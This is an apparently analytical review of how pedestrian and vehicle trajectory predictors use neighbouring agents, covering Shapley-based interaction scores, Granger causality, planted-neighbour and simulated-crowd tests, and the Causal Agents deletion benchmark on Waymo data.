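The variant Trajectron++Edge has a separate link for each neighbour, so two pedestrians can affect the target differently. Its history encoder is also one layer deeper. If this variant had relied on the neighbours where the original did not, the original's merging of neighbours would have been a likely cause.

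The three common benchmarks were ETH-UCY, Stanford Drone and nuScenes. The researchers also used SportVU, where they expected neighbours to matter more. They removed its short scenes and randomly chose 7,000 of the rest for training and 100 for testing.

On datasets with several types of agent, they averaged the results over the types, which could hide a difference between, say, pedestrians and cars.

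### Errors with and without neighbours

On all three common benchmarks, the target's own past contributed by far the most, and the social interaction score was close to zero. Each cell in the next table gives a trained model's error with neighbours, followed by its error after the researchers removed all neighbours.

| Dataset | Model | minADE | minFDE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | Social-STGCNN | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.76 → 0.76 | −1.05 → −0.95 |
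| ETH-UCY | Trajectron++ | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.51 → 0.52 | −0.33 → −0.33 |
| ETH-UCY | Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.49 → 0.50 | −0.39 → −0.41 |
| Stanford Drone | PECNet (pixels) | 9.29 → 9.28 | 15.93 → 15.93 | – |
| Stanford Drone | Trajectron++ | 1.35 → 1.35 | 2.05 → 2.07 | 1.76 → 1.75 |
| Stanford Drone | Trajectron++Edge | 1.39 → 1.39 | 2.14 → 2.16 | 1.98 → 1.98 |
| nuScenes | Trajectron++ | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.52 → 0.50 |
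| nuScenes | Trajectron++Edge | 0.26 → 0.26 | 0.43 → 0.44 | −1.28 → −1.26 |
| SportVU | PECNet | 7.95 → 9.78 | 17.38 → 17.38 | – |
| SportVU | Trajectron++ | 4.86 → 6.62 | 5.31 → 8.98 | 5.99 → 6.77 |
| SportVU | Trajectron++Edge | 4.78 → 7.49 | 5.22 → 11.18 | 5.97 → 7.19 |

Distances are in metres on the three common benchmarks, except for PECNet. The paper gives no unit for SportVU. These figures are from the final version, published at ICLR 2022, and match the 2021 preprint. The Trajectron++ figures may differ from those in its original paper because Makansi and colleagues first fixed an error in how the code computed derivatives.

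On the common benchmarks, removing every neighbour changed minADE by at most 1 cm for the models measured in metres. NLL changed most for Social-STGCNN, where including the neighbours lowered it by 0.10. With neighbours, the model assigned about 10% more probability density to the true path, so it made slight use of them, although its best path was no closer to the truth.

On SportVU, removing the neighbours raised Trajectron++'s minADE by 36% and its minFDE by 69%. The best neighbour also contributed clearly more than the random agent, though the target's own past remained the most important input. PECNet relied mostly on the target's own past. Removing the neighbours did not change its minFDE, probably because it predicts the endpoint from the target's past and uses the neighbours only to fill in the path. minFDE is therefore the wrong measure for detecting PECNet's reliance on neighbours.

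Trajectron++Edge had the highest social interaction score. Makansi and colleagues attribute this to its stronger encoders, but its lead over the original seems to come mostly from forecasting worse without neighbours. Removing the neighbours raised its minADE by 2.71, compared with 1.76 for the original, a difference of 0.95. Only 0.08 of that difference comes from its lower error with neighbours present, and the other 0.87 comes from its higher error without them.

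A lone basketball player is also an unfamiliar input for a model trained on full games, which may explain part of the rise in error. The check with players from other games reduces this concern, because it keeps the court full and led to the same conclusions. Training a model on SportVU without neighbours would show how much of the difference it could recover from the target's past, but the paper reports such retraining only for ETH-UCY.

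On ETH-UCY, Trajectron++ had a mean minADE of 0.30 m whether it was trained with or without neighbours. The two versions were within 1 cm of each other in four of the five scenes. In the fifth, ETH, the version without neighbours did better, at 0.58 m against 0.61 m.

The researchers also replaced Trajectron++'s interaction encoder with a component that learns which agents to link. They trained three versions on the University scene, each with different prior assumptions about the links. With neighbours, these versions had a minADE of 0.31 or 0.32 m, compared with 0.30 m for the original. When the researchers cut the links, all three improved to 0.30 m. This suggests that the versions had learned to use the neighbours a little and that doing so made their predictions slightly worse, although the researchers took it as further evidence that the models do not learn interactions on such data.

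### Two basketball plays

The averages hide large differences between scenes. Makansi and colleagues show two SportVU forecasts by Trajectron++Edge. In one, the target's past accounts for nearly all of the accuracy, and the other players contribute almost nothing.

The other scene is a counterattack. Three players and the ball improve the forecast, while the target's own past contributes relatively little, which is the reverse of the pattern across the whole dataset. A sixth agent is moving to the right, opposite to where the target will go, and makes the forecast worse. The social interaction score counts only the most helpful neighbour, so the harmful one has no effect on it.

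These two scenes show that the method can detect strong reliance on neighbours in a single forecast, which makes the near-zero results elsewhere more credible. Because the researchers picked them as illustrations, the scenes don't show how common either pattern is.

### What a near-zero score permits one to conclude

The score can be near zero even when the model uses the neighbours, because they may only make the forecasts worse, or redundant neighbours may split the credit. Makansi and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say that a score of zero indicates that the model uses none of the neighbours.

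On the common benchmarks, the error barely changed without any neighbours, which makes both explanations unlikely. Strong help and strong harm cannot have cancelled out in most scenes, because the maximum would then have been large. Together, these results are good evidence that neighbours had little effect on accuracy in typical scenes.

Scores averaged over a dataset are much weaker evidence about rare scenes. If the best neighbour lowers the error by 0.5 m in 2% of scenes and does nothing in the rest, the score is 1 cm. Hugenholtz and colleagues counted about 2% of vehicle pairs in nuScenes as safety-critical, so 2% is a realistic figure. A researcher who cares about such scenes should compute the score on them separately, selecting them by a rule that does not depend on the model's contributions. Selecting the scenes with the highest contributions would reintroduce the selection bias.

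### Granger causality

Even a large positive score says only that a neighbour's past helped the forecast. Whether the neighbour influenced the target is a further question, and Makansi and colleagues approach it through Granger causality, an idea that the economist Clive Granger formalised in 1969. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves the prediction of the other, given the past of everything else in the data. In terms of the variance of the prediction error, neighbour j Granger-causes target i if

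var(error for i, using every past) < var(error for i, using every past except j's)

Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, also gives a standard measure of the strength of Granger causality, the logarithm of the variance without the other series' past divided by the variance with it. If leaving out a child's past raises the variance of a man's predicted position from 0.25 to 0.36 m², the strength is ln(0.36/0.25), or about 0.36. Elvira stresses that the name "Granger causality" is misleading, because the definition concerns prediction and does not by itself imply that changing one series would change the other.

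Researchers applied the idea to pedestrians well before the Shapley study. *Socially Constrained Structural Learning for Groups Detection in Crowd* (2015) tests pairs of paths for Granger causality in both directions and uses the stronger result as a clue that two people belong to the same group. Finding groups doesn't depend much on whether one companion follows the other or both are heading for the same café, but claims about influence depend heavily on that difference.

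Makansi and colleagues list three assumptions under which Granger's criterion identifies real causal influence.

One agent must affect another only after a delay long enough for the data to capture. *CausalTime* (2023), a paper on testing methods that infer causes from time series, notes that many real series are sampled too slowly for this. Suppose three cars drive in a line, and each driver reacts to the car ahead after 0.25 s. nuScenes has one sample every 0.5 s, so one sample may show only the first car braking and the next may show all three braking. The first car then appears to affect the third directly. Elvira shows more generally that keeping only every second or third sample can change which series appear to be linked.

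**No common cause is missing from the data.** Elvira gives the example of breathing, which affects both heart rate and blood pressure. If nobody records breathing, the other two may appear to influence each other. An unrecorded traffic light can have the same effect with two cars. A missing intermediate cause is less serious. If the sensors miss the second of three cars in a line, the first car's braking still affects the third, and the only error is that the influence appears direct.

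**The prediction is the best possible.** The predictor has to use all the information about the target's future that the recorded pasts contain. No trained network is certain to do this, and for a near-zero score this assumption matters more than the others.

Noisy measurements are another problem, and Elvira lists them among the usual reasons for false or missing links. Suppose the target and a friend walk at the same speed, and a tracker measures each speed with some error. The average of the two measurements is a better estimate of the target's speed than the target's measurement alone, so the friend's past improves the forecast even if neither person is adjusting to the other at that moment.

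The Shapley analysis differs from a Granger test in two ways. It examines one trained model, whereas a Granger test compares the best predictions with and without an input, which in practice means fitting two models. It also averages an input's effect over many subsets of the other inputs, whereas a Granger test always includes all of them. The second difference matters when neighbours are redundant. If two people block the same path, neither Granger-causes the target's turn, because the other already provides the information, but both receive Shapley credit. A Granger test that removes a whole group at once would detect the pair's influence.

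### Data without influence, or a model that missed it

When a contribution is near zero, the neighbour may not have affected the target, or the model may have failed to learn that it did. Trajectron++ learned to use neighbours on the SportVU basketball data, so its design alone does not explain its near-zero score on ETH-UCY. But neighbours' influence is easier to learn from basketball, where useful examples are common. Makansi and colleagues point out that a simple linear filter predicts most scenes in the common pedestrian benchmarks well, and that people in them mostly walk towards their destinations and avoid interacting. A network may need far more data to learn from the few exceptions.

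Retraining also cannot show why neighbours made so little difference on ETH-UCY. A version of Trajectron++ trained without neighbours did as well as the full model. This could be because the neighbours' pasts contained nothing useful, or because there were too few training examples for the model to learn to use them. The measurements show only that neighbours hardly changed the average accuracy of these trained models, which does not establish the paper's claim that the models are "unable to reason about interactions" on these benchmarks. To show that a model missed an influence, a researcher needs scenes in which the influence is known to exist.

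## Building test scenes in which a neighbour has to matter

A recording shows what a pedestrian did with the neighbours present, but not what the pedestrian would have done if one of them had been missing, because nobody can replay the scene without that person.

To get scenes where they know how the target should react, researchers have tried selecting recorded scenes, adding artificial neighbours, simulating whole crowds and shifting the observed positions by a few centimetres.

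### Selecting recorded scenes

Kothari and colleagues' pedestrian benchmark, TrajNet++, sorts scenes by what the target does. If the target hardly moves, the scene is static. If an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for extrapolating noisy motion, predicts the endpoint closely enough, the scene is linear. A remaining scene is interacting if the target follows someone, avoids someone coming the other way, walks beside a companion, or has anyone in a region in front of them at any moment of the forecast period. All other scenes are non-interacting. The benchmark consists mainly of interacting scenes.

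Selecting scenes in which agents interact makes some differences between predictors easier to see. On these scenes, *Social NCE* reports that an extra training task meant to make predictors more socially aware cut collision rates by 9.5% to 37.5%.

But the label "interacting" does not establish that a neighbour influenced the target. In a busy street there is nearly always someone in front, so a person who turns towards a shop door can meet the definition even if the neighbour had no effect on them. The rule also leaves out real interactions. If the other person gives way and the target walks straight on, the scene is classed as linear.

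The rule also puts straight-line baselines at a disadvantage because it admits only scenes in which the Kalman filter failed. A constant-velocity forecast will usually do badly in those scenes, so beating it is weak evidence that a model uses neighbours. A fairer rule would not depend on the target's reaction. One option is to test whether two paths would have crossed if neither driver had slowed down, as Mészáros and colleagues did to link vehicles.

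The nearest equivalent for road traffic is the interactive task of Waymo Open Motion. Its scenes also don't show what either agent would have done alone.

### Planting a neighbour

A researcher can also add a person to a recorded scene and run the model again. If the added person stands in the target's way, the forecast should avoid them, since people don't walk through each other. The recorded future is no longer a valid answer, because the real target had nobody there to avoid. The test therefore has to measure how much room the forecast leaves around the added person, not its distance from the recorded path.

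In *SocialCircle*, Wong, Xia and You (2023) added "manual neighbours" to scenes, each walking in a straight line at constant speed. Their model divides the target's surroundings into eight sectors and receives, for each sector, the neighbours' average distance and average bearing from the target and how far they moved during the history.

The paper shows the results as pictures of a few ETH-UCY scenes. Twelve of the pictures, in four series of three, vary the planted person's speed or distance. The forecasts changed more when the planted person was faster or closer. The paper does not report how often this happened or how far the paths moved. Each picture contains 20 randomly generated paths, and in those that vary position, markers point to a path that changed a lot. The pictures are therefore poor evidence of the typical effect.

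In the most informative scene, which is in the appendix, the planted person stays 2.97 m away at the same speed, and only their walking direction changes. The forecasts were almost identical across four directions because the model receives how far each neighbour moved, but not which way. One forecast risked a collision, and another avoided someone who was not on a collision course.

Wong and colleagues then added the walking direction as a fourth input. The forecasts responded to it, but many of the paths looked worse, and the ADE on Stanford Drone rose from 6.54 to 6.84 pixels. The same network without the SocialCircle inputs scored 6.73. So the version that scored best of the three on this benchmark cannot distinguish someone approaching from someone walking away.

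A follow-up paper, *SocialCircle+* (Wong, Xia and colleagues, 2024), added a map of obstacles and repeated the test with planted people, again showing the results only in pictures. It planted a person at four distances from one target, starting at 0.5 m, and the closest person changed the forecast most. For two targets, it tested a planted person at four speeds.

Some of the other results show why a test needs pass criteria fixed in advance. Adding a person below the target in the picture changed the forecast from right turns to straight walking, and the paper suggests that the model treated the two people as a group. Adding a person above the target changed little, unlike in the earlier paper, and the suggested reason is that the physical surroundings had "covered" the effect. Both explanations are possible, but if the test accepts either outcome, a model will pass whether or not the added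 person changes its forecast.

The paper does measure the effect of setting the whole social input to zero. Zero is also the value for an empty sector in the original SocialCircle. For its most accurate model on Stanford Drone, the ADE rose from 6.44 to 6.62 pixels. On NBA basketball, with a four-second forecast, it rose from 1.14 to 1.19 m. Setting the map input to zero raised the errors more, to 6.96 pixels and 1.45 m. A simpler Transformer version did better on Stanford Drone without the social input, with its error falling from 16.11 to 15.98 pixels. The model does react in the pictured scenes, but over a whole dataset the social input made only a modest difference to accuracy.

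Zou, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Who Walks With You Matters*, showed two interventions, each in one scene. Their model processes companions and strangers in separate branches. In a street scene from ETH-UCY, they added a stranger walking towards the target. The forecast paths shifted, and the stranger branch's share of the model's internal signal more than doubled. In a Stanford Drone scene, they added a companion. The companion branch's share rose, and the stranger branch's stayed about the same.

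Each share was measured in only one scene, and the shift in the forecasts is shown only in pictures. A share also measures the size of an internal signal, so it has the same weakness as an attention weight. The stranger branch's steady share is unsurprising, because that branch never receives companions. Reacting to neighbours also did not improve accuracy everywhere. On Zara1, the source of the first scene, a version of the model without either branch had a lower ADE than the full model (0.13 m against 0.17 m), although the full model was better on average over ETH-UCY (0.18 m against 0.24 m).

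### Simulating crowds with known influence

In a simulator, the missing half of the experiment is available. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, used ORCA, a program in which each agent heads for a goal and steers to avoid collisions. They ran each scene once with everyone present and again with one neighbour removed. The true effect of neighbour i is the average distance between the target's two paths:

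E_i = average distance between y (everyone present) and y_i (without i)

Each simulated agent reacts only to others who are nearby and within a 210° field of view, which allows a finer classification:

| Type of neighbour | True effect | Ever visible to the target? | Average per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-causal | Below 0.02 | Either | 1.31 |
| Direct causal | Above 0.1 | Yes | 8.35 |
| Indirect causal | Above 0.1 | No | 0.48 |

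An indirect causal neighbour affects the target through someone else. For example, an elderly person makes a second pedestrian change course, and that pedestrian makes the target slow down. The average scene has 13.03 agents, so about two neighbours per scene have effects between the thresholds and belong to no type.

The researchers then removed the same neighbours from the model's input and measured how far its forecast moved. The average causal error (ACE) is the mean gap between the forecast's movement and the true effect:

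ACE = average over i of | Ê_i − E_i |

Here Ê_i is the average distance between the forecasts with and without neighbour i. If removing the neighbour moves the target's real path by 0.8 m and the forecast by 0.3 m, the causal error is 0.5 m. The measure ignores direction, so a forecast that moves 0.8 m to the wrong side has a causal error of zero.

Six recent predictors, trained on 20,000 simulated scenes, had these errors:

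| Measure | Range over six models |
|---|---|
| ADE | 0.237–0.329 |
| Causal error, non-causal neighbours | 0.024–0.049 |
| Causal error, direct causal neighbours | 0.330–0.723 |
| Causal error, indirect causal neighbours | 0.354–0.724 |

Rahimi and colleagues concluded that the models were already fairly robust to neighbours who don't matter. The small errors in the second row only weakly support this, because a model that ignored every neighbour would, by definition, have a causal error below 0.02 for non-causal neighbours, which is lower than the error of any of the six models.

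The errors for causal neighbours are better evidence of a problem. A plot for AutoBots, one of the predictors, shows that its forecasts usually shifted less than the real paths did, especially for indirect neighbours. The model with the lowest ADE had the highest causal error for both direct and indirect neighbours, so better accuracy did not mean lower causal error.

Even in a simulator, the effects of individual neighbours don't simply add up. The target often changed its path when the researchers removed more than two non-causal neighbours together. This is the redundancy problem again, so labels for individual neighbours can't be used to predict the effect of removing a group.

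In an earlier experiment on simulated crowds, Kothari and colleagues showed that networks can learn a good deal about neighbours when the data contain enough interaction. A network without an interaction encoder had an ADE of 0.32 m, and its forecast paths collided with each other in 19.0% of scenes. Their best encoder reduced these figures to 0.24 m and 0.6%. Collisions between the target's forecast and the neighbours' true paths fell much less, from 7.1% to 5.3%, so the encoder did more to keep the forecasts apart than to improve predictions of where people would really be.

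The simulated labels may also help with real data. Rahimi and colleagues trained AutoBots on real paths and also trained it to rank neighbours in simulated scenes by their true effect. With a quarter of the ETH-UCY training data, its ADE was 0.516 m, about the same as ordinary AutoBots with all the data (0.517 m). Mixing in simulated paths without the ranking task did not help at that size (0.542 m, against 0.539 m without them). This suggests that ETH-UCY contains some usable neighbour influence that ordinary training misses. A removal test could confirm this by showing that the improved forecasts depend more on real neighbours.

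Simulated people, however, are poor substitutes for real ones. ORCA's forecasts of the paths in ETH-UCY had an ADE of 1.28 m, compared with 0.51 m for AutoBots. A model trained on real pedestrians might therefore fail a simulated test because it forecasts what people do rather than what ORCA does. The test is fairest for models trained in the same simulator, where it measures what a model design can learn.

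### Shifting the observed positions slightly

*Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether predictors still keep people apart after small changes to the target's observed positions. A collision meant that two forecast paths came within 0.2 m of each other. Across six predictors, the collision rate was 7.3% to 16.3% with the original positions and 59.1% to 89.8% with the most damaging small shifts found. For three of the six, the average shift was under 5 cm.

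Random errors raised the collision rate much less than deliberately chosen shifts did. For the network D-Pool, random noise averaging about 20 cm raised the rate from 7.3% to 17.6%, while chosen shifts averaging 4.2 cm raised it to 88.0%. The result is therefore a worst case that ordinary tracking errors would rarely produce.

A collision after a small shift does not show that these models ignore neighbours, because much of the fragility can come from how a model extrapolates the target's own past. For example, moving the last observed position 5 cm sideways also changes the latest displacement by 5 cm. After twelve steps, a constant-velocity forecast has then moved by 0.05 + 12 × 0.05 = 0.65 m, which is easily enough to cause a collision. Saadatnejad and colleagues found that noise in the last observed point affected the forecasts most, and that the damaging shifts were also largest near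 the end of the history.

One pictured scene also provides direct evidence that the models used information about neighbours. The researchers chose the shifts as if the other people's forecasts would stay fixed, but the model moved those forecasts out of the way, so no collision followed. A model that forecast each person separately could not have done this. The reaction was still too weak or unreliable to prevent collisions when the shifts were better chosen.

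Social Forces, a hand-written model in which pedestrians repel one another, produced collisions in at most 1.3% of cases when given shifts chosen for the learned models. This comparison favours Social Forces because the shifts were not tailored to it. However, learned models given each other's shifts still produced collisions in 41% to 88% of cases, which suggests that they share a weakness.

In the same paper, the researchers made two pedestrians' straight paths cross at a chosen future step, added a little noise, ran each arrangement 1,000 times and counted the collisions. D-Pool and an older network, Social LSTM, both produced many. The collision rate did not fall steadily for later crossings, although these leave more time to react.

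### A worked test

Suppose a pedestrian walks straight ahead at 1.25 m/s, or 0.5 m per step, for the usual eight observed steps. The researcher runs the model on this scene alone, then adds one other person and runs it again with the same random numbers. Clearance is the smallest distance between the forecast path and the added person, including between steps.

| Planted person | Time until a straight path reaches them | To pass |
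|---|---|---|
| Standing 0.5 m ahead | 0.4 s | Forecast moves by at least 0.2 m |
| Standing 1 m ahead | 0.8 s | Forecast moves by at least 0.2 m |
| Standing 2 m ahead | 1.6 s | Clearance of at least 0.5 m |
| Standing 4 m ahead | 3.2 s | Clearance of at least 0.5 m |
| 4 m ahead, walking towards the target at 1.25 m/s | 1.6 s | Clearance of at least 0.5 m |
| 4 m ahead, walking away at 1.25 m/s | Never | Forecast moves by less than 0.2 m |
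| Standing 4 m to the side | Never | Forecast moves by less than 0.2 m |

The forecast may pass on either side or stop. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the researcher should fix them before running the model. If the model predicts several paths, a reasonable rule is that those breaking the clearance limit should have a total probability below 5%. For the approaching person, the researcher should measure clearance from the model's forecast of that person, since both people may step aside.

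The criterion is weaker for the two closest positions because they leave the target almost no time to react. These positions are also unnatural, since a real walker would normally have slowed or turned before coming within half a metre of someone. The positions at 2 m and 4 m therefore matter most. A good forecast should show the same sideways step at 4 m as at 2 m, since the target still has to get past, but the step can come later.

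One scene is not enough, so the researcher could repeat the test on 200 recorded people who walk straight with few others around. These people would be chosen to walk in different directions, so that a bias like the one in the Hotel scene doesn't determine the result. If the model passes for 90% of them, the standard error of that pass rate is about 2 percentage points.

If the model failed at 2 m and 4 m, that would be evidence that it misses an obvious influence. A near-zero score on ordinary data cannot provide that evidence. A pass would show that the model can react when someone blocks the way, but not how well it handles subtler interactions.

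The last two rows are for detecting models that react indiscriminately to neighbours. A model that steps 0.6 m aside whenever anyone is within 5 m fails these two rows and passes the other five, whereas a constant-velocity forecast passes only these two. The original SocialCircle receives identical inputs whether the person is walking towards the target or away from it, so it cannot reliably pass the rows for both.

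The test can also expose sudden changes in a predictor's behaviour. The model of Zou and colleagues treats a neighbour as a companion if the neighbour's distances from the target over the eight observed steps add up to 20 m or less. The sum is 18 m for the person standing 0.5 m ahead and 22 m for the person at 1 m. The model would therefore treat the nearer person as a companion and the other as a stranger, although both are standing in the way.

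## Checking the model against human judgements of which agents matter

People who watch a recording of traffic can usually tell which road users a driver had to take into account. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, collected such judgements for the validation scenes of Waymo Open Motion. They then deleted the agents that nobody had picked and measured how prediction errors changed. If those agents had no influence, the driver would have taken the same path without them, so the recorded path is still a valid answer.

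### The labels

The only target is the self-driving car that recorded the scene, because its cameras and laser scanners show the traffic from its position. The labelling instructions define a causal agent as one whose presence would change a human driver's behaviour in any way, including because of something the agent was likely to do. Labellers watched each 20-second recording and marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian that was causal at any time. All other agents are non-causal.

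Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as causal if at least one of them marked it. Their instructions were to include an agent when in doubt, since deleting an agent that matters would spoil the test. Most causal agents got all five votes, but 24% got only one.

In ambiguous situations, labellers did not have to trace chains of influence. If the self-driving car is behind a queue of five cars, only the car directly in front counts as causal, even though if the first car braked, it could eventually affect all the others.

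On average, 13% of the agents in a scene are causal. Causal agents are on average 28.4 m from the self-driving car, compared with 49.4 m for all agents. Cyclists are the most likely to be causal and pedestrians the least. Roelofs and colleagues suggest this is because cyclists share the road with the car, whereas many pedestrians are on the pavement.

The labels cover 20 seconds, but each scene a model receives and forecasts lasts only 9.1 seconds, so some agents are labelled causal because of something that happens outside that window. Non-causal agents do not have this problem, because no labeller thought they mattered at any point.

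### Four deletions and two measures

The researchers made four altered versions of each scene by deleting:

- all non-causal agents;
- randomly chosen non-causal agents, as many as the scene has causal ones;
- all static agents (those that move by no more than 0.1 m), whether causal or not;
- all causal agents.

To delete an agent, they marked it as invalid at every time step, after checking that each model ignored invalid entries.

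An ordinary average of the errors can hide the effect of a deletion, because gains in some scenes cancel losses in others. The main measure, Abs(Δ), therefore averages the size of the change in each scene:

Abs(Δ) = (1/n) Σ | minADE of scene i after deletion − minADE of scene i before |

Here is the calculation for two scenes, in metres:

| | Before | After | Change | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
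| Scene 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| Scene 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |

The average error is the same before and after, but Abs(Δ) is 0.20 m, or 50% of the original error. However, Abs(Δ) does not distinguish a model that gets worse from one that gets better.

The recorded path is also only one of several that the driver could reasonably have taken. Roelofs and colleagues therefore added an overlap measure that doesn't use it. On a grid of 0.5 m squares, they drew the model's six paths from before the deletion and its six from after it, then divided the number of squares that both sets touch by the number that either set touches. If the original paths touch 80 squares, the new ones touch 70 and they have 50 in common, the overlap is 50/100, or 0.5. A value of 1 means the two sets touch the same squares. The measure doesn't include probabilities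 or speeds, so it doesn't register a change in which the car brakes and then catches up along the same route.

### What happened after the deletions

The table shows Abs(Δ) as a percentage of the original minADE for three predictors trained to forecast only the self-driving car:

| Model | Original minADE | All non-causal | Equal number of non-causal | Static | All causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
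| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 37.5% | 16.4% | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 26.8% | 9.3% | 17.3% | 27.1% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 25.7% | 10.6% | 13.9% | 31.1% |

The researchers also tested three versions trained on all agents. Deleting the non-causal agents changed minADE by 25% to 38% across the six models.

Deleting the non-causal agents raised the average minADE by only 2% to 8%, for example from 0.376 m to 0.395 m for MultiPath++, so the figure of 25% to 38% is not a rise in average error. Deleting the causal agents raised the average minADE by 8% to 13%, and the rise was larger than for the non-causal agents in every model. All six models therefore benefited from the agents that people thought mattered. This is hard to see from Abs(Δ), which is almost the same for the two groups in SceneTransformer.

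In most scenes, the error changed by no more than 0.1 m, but in a few it changed by more than 1 m, sometimes by as much as 8 m. Best-of-six scoring helps explain these jumps. In one scene, SceneTransformer's six paths included the right turn that the car really made. After the researchers deleted the non-causal agents, none of the six did, so even the best path was far from the true one.

Deleting the non-causal agents reduced MultiPath++'s error in 43.0% of scenes, and deleting the causal ones reduced it in 42.7%. Roelofs and colleagues found these improvements counterintuitive, but including an agent can improve forecasts on average and still worsen the forecast for a particular scene. A car ahead makes braking more likely, so a good model moves some of its predicted paths towards braking, which raises the error if the driver keeps going. The similarity of the two percentages is more worrying,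 because it means the labels barely predicted whether a deletion would help or harm MultiPath++. They did predict the size of the average harm, which was 4.9 cm without the causal agents and 1.9 cm without the non-causal ones.

The overlap measure gave a similar ranking. Forecasts changed least after the equal-number deletion, and much more when all the causal or all the non-causal agents were deleted. The sensitivity therefore does not come only from scoring against a single recorded path.

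### Why would irrelevant agents matter?

One explanation is overfitting. A model may learn accidental patterns in its training scenes, such as a link between the number of cars in a distant car park and the path of the self-driving car. When Roelofs and colleagues kept training MultiPath++ long after its validation error began to rise, it became more sensitive to the deletion. In one scene, making the road emptier led the overtrained model to forecast that the car would slow down. Jost and colleagues later found a similar sign of overfitting in QEANet, a vehicle predictor. The neighbours that worsened its predictions did so much more in validation scenes than in training scenes.

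Another possible explanation is that the altered scenes are unlike anything in the training data. Deleting all the non-causal agents removes about 87% of the agents in an average scene, and sensitivity rose with the share removed. But deleting more agents also removes more of whatever the model relies on, so this trend fits both explanations. The unfamiliar emptiness of the scenes cannot be the whole explanation, because the equal-number deletion left most scenes nearly as full as before and still changed the error by 8% to 16%.

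Roelofs and colleagues also suggest that the models inferred the shape of the road from other agents, including parked cars, although every model received a detailed map. Their evidence is a set of pictures in which the forecasts broke the rules of the road after the deletion. In one, some predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road.

The results for static agents only partly support this idea. If parked cars supplied useful information about the road, deleting them should raise the error. Deleting static agents did raise it slightly for MultiPath++ and Wayformer, but lowered it for all three versions of SceneTransformer, from 0.493 m to 0.462 m in the joint version. SceneTransformer may still have used parked cars to infer the road, even though including them increased its error overall. A more direct test would delete only the parked cars and compare a model that has the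 map with one trained without it.

### Objections to the benchmark

Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective. The single-vote rule puts most of the mistakes in the causal group, which probably contains many agents that did not matter, so the results for non-causal agents are more trustworthy than those for causal ones. The mislabelled agents may also explain some of the scenes where predictions improved after the causal agents were removed. The published labels show which labellers chose each agent, so a researcher can repeat the test with only the agents that all five chose.

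A more serious difficulty is that an agent can be informative without being causal. Rahimi and colleagues object that the labels leave out indirect influence. In the queue of five cars, the first car's braking is an early sign that the car directly in front will slow down. A good predictor should use that sign, but the benchmark would count this as sensitivity to an irrelevant agent.

Rahimi and colleagues also point out that people judged the agents one by one, while the test deletes them together, which raises the redundancy problem again. If two pedestrians block the road, a literal reading of the instructions makes each one non-causal, because the other would still block the road. But if both were deleted, the recorded path would be the wrong answer. The problem is probably smaller in the Waymo scenes than in their simulated crowds, because the Waymo labellers counted doubtful cases as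 causal and many non-causal agents are parked or far away.

The equal-number deletion partly addresses this objection. It removes far fewer agents, so the scene stays more natural and the deletion is less likely to remove a whole group that mattered. Averaged over the six models, Abs(Δ) fell from 0.131 m to 0.051 m, which suggests that much of the original 0.131 m came from deleting so many agents at once. Deleting the same number of causal agents changed the error by 0.145 m, nearly three times as much, so the models did distinguish between the groups to some extent.

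That comparison matches the number of agents but not their distance. Causal agents are much closer on average, so a model that simply gave more weight to nearby agents would show a similar difference. Choosing non-causal agents at matching distances would be a better control.

### Training on scenes with agents missing

Roelofs and colleagues tried to reduce the sensitivity by deleting agents at random during training. They first did this without using the labels, dropping "context" agents (those that the Waymo benchmark does not ask models to forecast) with a probability of 10%. The model was the version of MultiPath++ trained on all agents:

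| Training | Original minADE | Abs(Δ) without non-causal agents | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.900 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |
| Drop any context agent | 0.948 m | 0.209 m | 22.0% |
| Drop static context agents only | 0.819 m | 0.183 m | 22.3% |

Dropping any context agent during training made the model less sensitive but also less accurate. Dropping only static ones made it less sensitive and more accurate, probably because static agents are less likely to be causal. But some static agents are causal, such as a van parked across the lane. Deleting the van while keeping the recorded swerve around it teaches the model that the van did not affect the swerve.

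Using the labels avoids this, but they exist only for the validation scenes. The researchers therefore moved about 30,000 of those scenes into the training set and kept the rest for testing. Randomly dropping non-causal agents lowered the minADE from 0.395 m to 0.373 m and Abs(Δ) from 0.150 m to 0.138 m. As a share of the original error, the sensitivity fell only from 38.0% to 37.0%, so most of the improvement was in general accuracy.

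More training data had a larger effect. Increasing it from 10% to 100% of the training set cut the minADE from 1.222 m to 0.900 m and Abs(Δ) from 0.448 m to 0.226 m. Half of the data was enough for most of the gain, and the last fifth made little difference.

Rahimi and colleagues tried the same remedy on pedestrians, dropping non-causal agents from simulated scenes that they mixed into the training data for ETH-UCY. The ADE was 0.508 m with the remedy and 0.507 m without it, so the remedy did not make the model more accurate on ETH-UCY. This is weak evidence against the remedy, since ADE does not measure sensitivity to irrelevant agents.

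### Building the selection into the model

Two later predictors try to separate relevant from irrelevant information without using human labels in training.

Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024), in *Curb Your Attention*, presented CRiTIC, in which a separate network estimates which agents influence which others. For each neighbour j of a target, it produces a gate e_j between 0 (no influence) and 1. The gate changes what the neighbour contributes to an attention layer:

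contribution of j = α_j × [ e_j v_j + c (1 − e_j) × noise ]

Here α_j is the attention weight, v_j the neighbour's vector and c the strength of the noise. During training, a closed gate replaces the neighbour's information with random noise, so the model forecasts better if it opens the gates of useful neighbours. A penalty on open gates stops it from opening them all. After training, c is zero, and a threshold turns each gate fully on or off. Raising the threshold leaves fewer links between agents.

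*CaDeT* (Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli, 2024) splits the information around each agent into a "causal" part and a "spurious" part, using two attention masks, one of which gives high weight to whatever the other gives low weight. Training randomly alters the spurious part many times and penalises the model if its prediction error varies between alterations. The final forecast uses only the causal part. The names describe how training treats the two parts, and do not show that the model has identified which agents influenced which.

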